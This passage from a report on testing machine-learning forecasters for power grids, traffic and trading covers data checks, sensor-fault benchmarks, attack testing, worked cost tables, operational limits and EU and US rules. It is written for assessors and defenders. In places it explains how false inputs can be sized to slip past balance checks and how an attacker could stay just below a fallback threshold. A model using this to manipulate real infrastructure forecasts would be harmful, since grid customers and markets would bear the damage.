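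### Protecting the readings themselves

Protecting the data limits how much an attacker can change a forecaster's inputs, whichever model is used. In an authenticated feed, each meter uses a secret key to compute a code from its reading and a running counter. The receiver checks the code and rejects any message altered or replayed in transit. However, a compromised meter can still sign false readings with a valid key. Ma and colleagues cite research in which attackers altered the measurements that solar inverters report. Authentication also can't stop spoof orders on an exchange or a cart full of phones that mimics a traffic jam, because those messages come from the accounts and devices they claim to.

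Taking the median of several independent sources limits the effect of a false one. Suppose two weather services forecast 30°C and 31°C, and an attacker makes a third report 20°C. The average is 27°C, but the median is 30°C. With three sources, only one of them false, the median always lies between the other two values. As with a second load forecast, this works only if the services don't depend on the same weather model.

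Cross-checks use relationships that true readings must satisfy, such as the balance between a substation's load and its feeders. If the operator knows this balance to within 1%, an attacker who controls only the substation's meter can change a reading of 500 MW by about 5 MW before the check detects it. In the linear example, this limit cuts the worst case from 40 to 10 MW without retraining or loss of accuracy.

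An attacker who also controls the feeder meters can keep the balance intact. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) cites an attack on grid data that evaded both conventional bad-data checks and deep-learning detectors. Cross-checks are therefore most useful with meters that an attacker would have to compromise separately, such as the power plants' own.

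The checks also have to cover every series the model uses. In the tests by Liu, Park and colleagues, altering one of the nine other series raised the error on the target series by 20% under the simpler attack, and altering five doubled it. The target's own readings were correct, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack.

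## Testing and limiting a forecaster before it drives decisions

Whether a particular forecaster is safe to use depends on the operator's own data checks, reserves and costs, so published attack results aren't enough to establish it. An assessor has to test the whole path from the input data to the decision. The data checks should be examined before the attack tests, because they determine how large an attack to test. The pass mark should also be set in advance, because one chosen after seeing the results is worth very little.

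### Inputs and budgets

The assessor first lists every input the forecaster uses, including those few people think of as data, such as the holiday calendar. For each input, the list needs to show who could alter it and the largest false change that would pass the checks. That change, in megawatts or degrees, becomes the attack budget. The table gives invented entries for the 30,000 MW grid in the reserve example.

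| Input | Who could alter it | Check | Largest false change that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered demand | Anyone who controls the metering system | Generation plus net imports, accurate to 1% | 300 MW |
| Temperature forecast | One of three weather services, or someone who has compromised it | Median of the three | 1.5°C, if the other two differ by that much |
| Solar output | The plants' owners | Zero at night, never above capacity | Full capacity at midday |
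| Holiday calendar | The staff who maintain it | None | A working day marked as a holiday |

A standard budget of 10% per reading would be too loose for metered demand and would miss the calendar problem. The assessor should also measure the values in the last column by feeding false values to a copy of the checks, because documentation often describes checks that someone has since switched off or loosened.

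The copy used for testing should be separate from the live system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US infrastructure security agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, recommends starting on equipment built for testing. Operators can then move to realistic systems outside production, and only after that to the live system.

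### Clean data, noise and ordinary faults

Before attacking the model, the assessor measures its error on clean data and then with random noise of the same size as the planned attack. The error under noise shows how much of the attack's damage any disturbance of that size would have caused. The assessor should also run every test on a simple linear forecaster, because if the transformer is only slightly more accurate on clean data, that small gain has to justify any extra risk.

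Ordinary faults need a separate test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns unintended shifts in the data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) provides a ready-made test with eight simulated sensor faults and open-source code.

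| Fault | Strongest version |
|---|---|
| Drift | An offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Swings shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation equal to the data's own |
| Spike | One reading off by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window slowed down by a factor of five |
| Time compression | Half the window speeded up by a factor of ten, with the last value repeated |
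| Stuck sensor | The same value throughout the window |
| Missing data | A gap of half the window in every series |

For each test window, the benchmark picks a severity at random between zero and the strongest version. Most of the faults affect only some of the series, up to half of them. The score for a fault $p$ is

$$D_p = \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

so a score of 2 means that the fault doubles the mean squared error. The benchmark reports the worst of the eight scores, together with the clean error and the error under that worst fault. All three are necessary because, as in the attack tests, the ratio alone flatters an inaccurate forecaster.

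The results support running a linear model alongside a transformer forecaster. On data from electricity transformers, PatchTST had the lowest error on clean data (0.431), just ahead of the linear model DLinear (0.438), but DLinear had the lowest error when each model was tested under its worst fault. On freeway data, PatchTST was again the most accurate on clean data, but it degraded more than every model except Chronos-2.

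Chronos-2 degraded more than any other model on both of those datasets. On two others, air pollution in Beijing and the output of a wind turbine, its error without an attack was no lower than that of a rule that repeats the last value. Those two tests covered only six hours ahead, so they don't contradict its good results elsewhere, but they show why an operator should measure accuracy on its own data.

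A defence against attacks can make ordinary faults more harmful to forecasts. Adversarial training with PGD reduced degradation on the pollution and wind data, where false values did the most harm. But it increased degradation on the freeway data, where stuck sensors and missing readings were the most harmful faults. Adding PatchTST's scaling step to models that lacked it increased average degradation on all four datasets.

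Windmann and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of the benchmark. They say that its scores can't be used to certify safety or set operating limits, and that an operator still has to test the model on faults recorded in its own system. The severity of each test fault also needs to be chosen carefully. If demand on the 30,000 MW grid has a standard deviation of 4,000 MW, the strongest drift is 3,000 MW, ten times what the balance check lets through. Running each fault with the checks on and then off shows how much the operator relies on them.

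### Attacks and scoring

Testing starts with a white-box attack whose search accounts for the data checks and uses enough steps and restarts that the damage stops growing. A query attack then shows whether that search missed anything, as it did with TimeMoE, and a transfer attack shows what an outsider might manage without any access to the model. Only query and transfer attacks are possible on a closed model such as TimeGPT, so the measured damage is a minimum and the pass mark should leave a larger margin.

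The attacks should aim to change the decision that depends on the forecast. For a grid, that means lowering the forecast in hours when reserves are tight. The assessor then runs each altered forecast through the operator's scheduling software and records the shortage and the decision regret. For a road, the assessor should measure how many drivers switch routes and how much longer the average trip takes. For a trading firm, the assessor should measure the share of orders that change direction and the money lost.

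A test also needs enough cases. If an attack causes no shortage on any of $n$ randomly chosen days, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of days when it would cause one is about $3/n$. Finding no shortages in 100 days is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, or about one day a month. This bound applies only to the attack that the assessor tried.

### One test sheet

The sheet below continues the reserve example, in which the operator holds 1,500 MW in reserve and the transformer's ordinary forecast is 900 MW too low. The linear model's forecast is 1,000 MW too low. Before testing, the operator sets two pass marks:

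- The average error over a month of 720 hours must not exceed 1,050 MW.
- The regret in any one hour must not exceed \$225,000, which is the cost of using the whole reserve without a shortage.

All the errors are invented, and in every row the forecast is too low.

| Test | Transformer error | Transformer regret | Linear error | Linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 900 MW | \$135,000 | 1,000 MW | \$150,000 |
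| Random noise, worst of 100 runs | 960 MW | \$144,000 | 1,040 MW | \$156,000 |
| Worst fault that passes the checks | 1,300 MW | \$195,000 | 1,350 MW | \$202,500 |
| Transfer attack | 1,450 MW | \$217,500 | 1,300 MW | \$195,000 |
| Query attack | 1,700 MW | \$2,215,000 | 1,400 MW | \$210,000 |
| White-box attack | 2,100 MW | \$6,195,000 | 1,400 MW | \$210,000 |

The transformer passes the test on average error, because one attacked hour raises the month's average error only to 902 MW, still below the linear model's 1,001 MW. But it fails on cost, because the query and white-box attacks both exhaust the reserve. An assessor who had tried only the transfer attack would have missed this failure and approved the transformer.

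The linear model passes both tests but costs \$15,000 more in every ordinary hour, or \$10.8 million a month. With one successful attack a month, the transformer is still cheaper overall (\$103.3 million against \$108.1 million), but with two it is more expensive. These totals treat a blackout like any other cost, which few operators or regulators would accept. The operator might reasonably keep the transformer for its accuracy and limit how much any single forecast can affect its decisions.

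### Limits outside the model

One such limit caps how far the schedule can fall below a second forecast. Suppose the operator uses the transformer's forecast but never schedules more than 400 MW below the linear model's forecast. On an ordinary day the two forecasts differ by 100 MW, so the cap has no effect. The operator could also add 600 MW of reserve, enough to cover the largest error found in the tests. The table shows the regret under the white-box attack, first when the linear model has its own data and then when the same false data also lower its forecast by 400 MW.

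| Limit | Linear model has its own data | Linear model reads the same false data |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$6,195,000 | \$6,195,000 |
| Cap of 400 MW | \$210,000 | \$3,210,000 |
| 600 MW of extra reserve | \$315,000 | \$315,000 |
| Both | \$210,000 | \$270,000 |

With shared data, the cap still cuts the loss by almost half but no longer prevents a shortage. If the second forecast came from another copy of the same pretrained model, both forecasts could fall together, in which case the cap would have no effect.

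The cap costs money when the transformer is right and the linear model is wrong. If demand falls 1,000 MW below the linear forecast, the cap makes the operator schedule 600 MW that nobody needs, which costs \$30,000 an hour. A cap on upward moves can be much looser, because in this example too much power costs far less than too little.

Extra reserve works even when every forecast is false, but the operator pays for it all the time. At an assumed \$5 per megawatt per hour on standby, 600 MW costs about \$2.2 million a month. It saves \$5.9 million in an attacked hour, so it pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every two to three months. Holding it only when supply is tight would cost less. The reserve also has to be independent of the forecast, because a battery that charges according to the same false forecast may be empty when the operator needs it.

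A fallback forecaster can take over when the main one becomes unreliable. CISA advises operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to systems without AI. A threshold on the difference between the two forecasts has the same weakness as the cap, because an attacker who knows that the switch happens at 400 MW can keep the difference just below that. An attacker might also trigger the switch on purpose if the fallback is easier to manipulate, so the fallback needs its own test sheet. It also has to run every day, because otherwise nobody will notice if it stops receiving data.

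Human approval suits day-ahead schedules, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm. It helps only if the reviewer has something to compare the forecast with. An attacked forecast of 27,900 MW looks normal by itself but stands out more beside a linear forecast of 29,000 MW. Someone who has approved a thousand good forecasts in a row may still miss a bad one. Frequent false alarms also wear people out, and CISA recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events expected. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to work without it.

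Limits on action also work for roads and trading. In the earlier two-road example, a false forecast moved 300 of 1,000 drivers and raised the average trip from 30 to 33.6 minutes. If the navigation service may divert only 50 drivers, the average rises to just 30.1 minutes, but the cap also leaves most drivers stuck in a real jam. Five services with the same model and the same cap could still divert 250 drivers in total and raise the average to 32.5 minutes, even though each service would pass its own test.

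A limit of 200 shares would have cut the trader's \$200 loss on 1,000 shares to \$40, but it would also have cut the gain from a correct forecast by four fifths.

Finally, someone needs the authority and the means to stop the system, and a fallback has to be ready when they do. A grid operator can return to the last approved schedule, and a signal controller can return to fixed timings. A trading firm can cancel its open orders, but it still holds the shares it has bought, so it needs a plan for those too. CISA recommends that operators include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their incident plans. A drill would show whether those steps work and how long they take.

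### What the EU AI Act requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main American and European rules for grids and trading expressly requires anyone to test a forecaster with adversarial inputs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples and poisoning among the attacks that developers must take measures against. Article 15 of the Act sets no attack budget or pass mark, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

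These duties don't apply yet. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, they start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Many forecasters may never fall under these duties, because Annex III covers only "safety components" of infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret that term. The Commission lists examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk:

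| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or stability | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing traffic controls | No |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |

The second example is surprising because the Commission sees no direct link to harm, even though it accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants and affect grid stability. The third suggests that a detector placed in front of a demand forecaster could be high-risk when the forecaster isn't. However, another example exempts anomaly detectors whose findings a human operator checks, so the boundary is unclear.

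The law has also changed since May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, from counting as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If software commits power plants directly from a forecast, a false forecast could cut off customers who depend on electricity for heating or medical equipment. The developer of such a forecaster would be unwise to rely on a draft example that predates the change.

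Even for a high-risk system, legal compliance wouldn't prove that anyone had tested it with an attack, so an assessor should ask for the attack results. Under the July amendment, a system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

### Rules for grids and trading

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the main power grid. These require operators to plan the next day's generation, demand and reserves, and to hold a reserve at least as large as the most severe single loss, such as the failure of the largest plant. An attack on a forecaster could cause an error larger than this reserve, because the reserve is sized for the loss of equipment and not for forecast errors. Another standard, CIP-012, protects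 real-time data sent between control centres, but it doesn't cover an outside weather feed. NERC's advice on using AI in real-time operations isn't binding.

CISA's guidance is also voluntary, but it is the most specific official advice for this purpose. CISA advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Its example of a monitored prediction system includes regular red teaming, in which the operator's own testers attack the system, but it doesn't specify how strong those attacks should be. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure for its own voluntary framework.

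Trading rules restrict an algorithm's orders more strictly than its input data. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or are clearly wrong in price or size, and to review these controls every year. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires similar limits and a way to cancel all open orders at once. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

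The EU regulation also requires firms to check that an algorithm keeps working in stressed markets, and to stress-test their systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the past six months. The stress test shows whether the systems can handle that volume, but doesn't check whether they can detect false data. Trading isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, whose finance entries cover credit scoring and insurance.

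The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest to requiring adversarial testing of forecasters. Under it, financial firms selected by regulators must let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, usually every three years. The testers could manipulate a forecaster's inputs, but the Act doesn't require them to. Order limits wouldn't necessarily catch an order caused by such manipulation. The reversed order in the earlier share example passes all of these controls because its size and price are ordinary.
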